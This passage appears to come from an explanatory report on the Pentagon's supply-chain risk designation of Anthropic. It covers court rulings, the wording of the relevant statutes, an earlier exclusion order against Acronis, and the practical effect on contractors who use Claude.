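Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic disagreed with the September ruling and was considering further review.

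The two laws are also worded differently. The law in the San Francisco case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case, the 2018 act behind the DeepSeek order, refers instead to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier.

A military that builds a model into its systems has reason to care whether the supplier might withhold or limit it during an operation. But an open restriction in a contract is very different from a hidden backdoor, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Press Rundown reports that anyone found a backdoor in Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry group CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

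The government's first order under the 2018 act excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from certain intelligence contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). An operator therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the government found tampering, feared foreign control or disagreed with a supplier about its terms.

The label has practical consequences whatever the reason for it. In April MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. If the electricity company used Claude while supplying a military base under a Pentagon contract, it might have to remove the model from that work at short notice, even if its own engineers had found nothing wrong with it.
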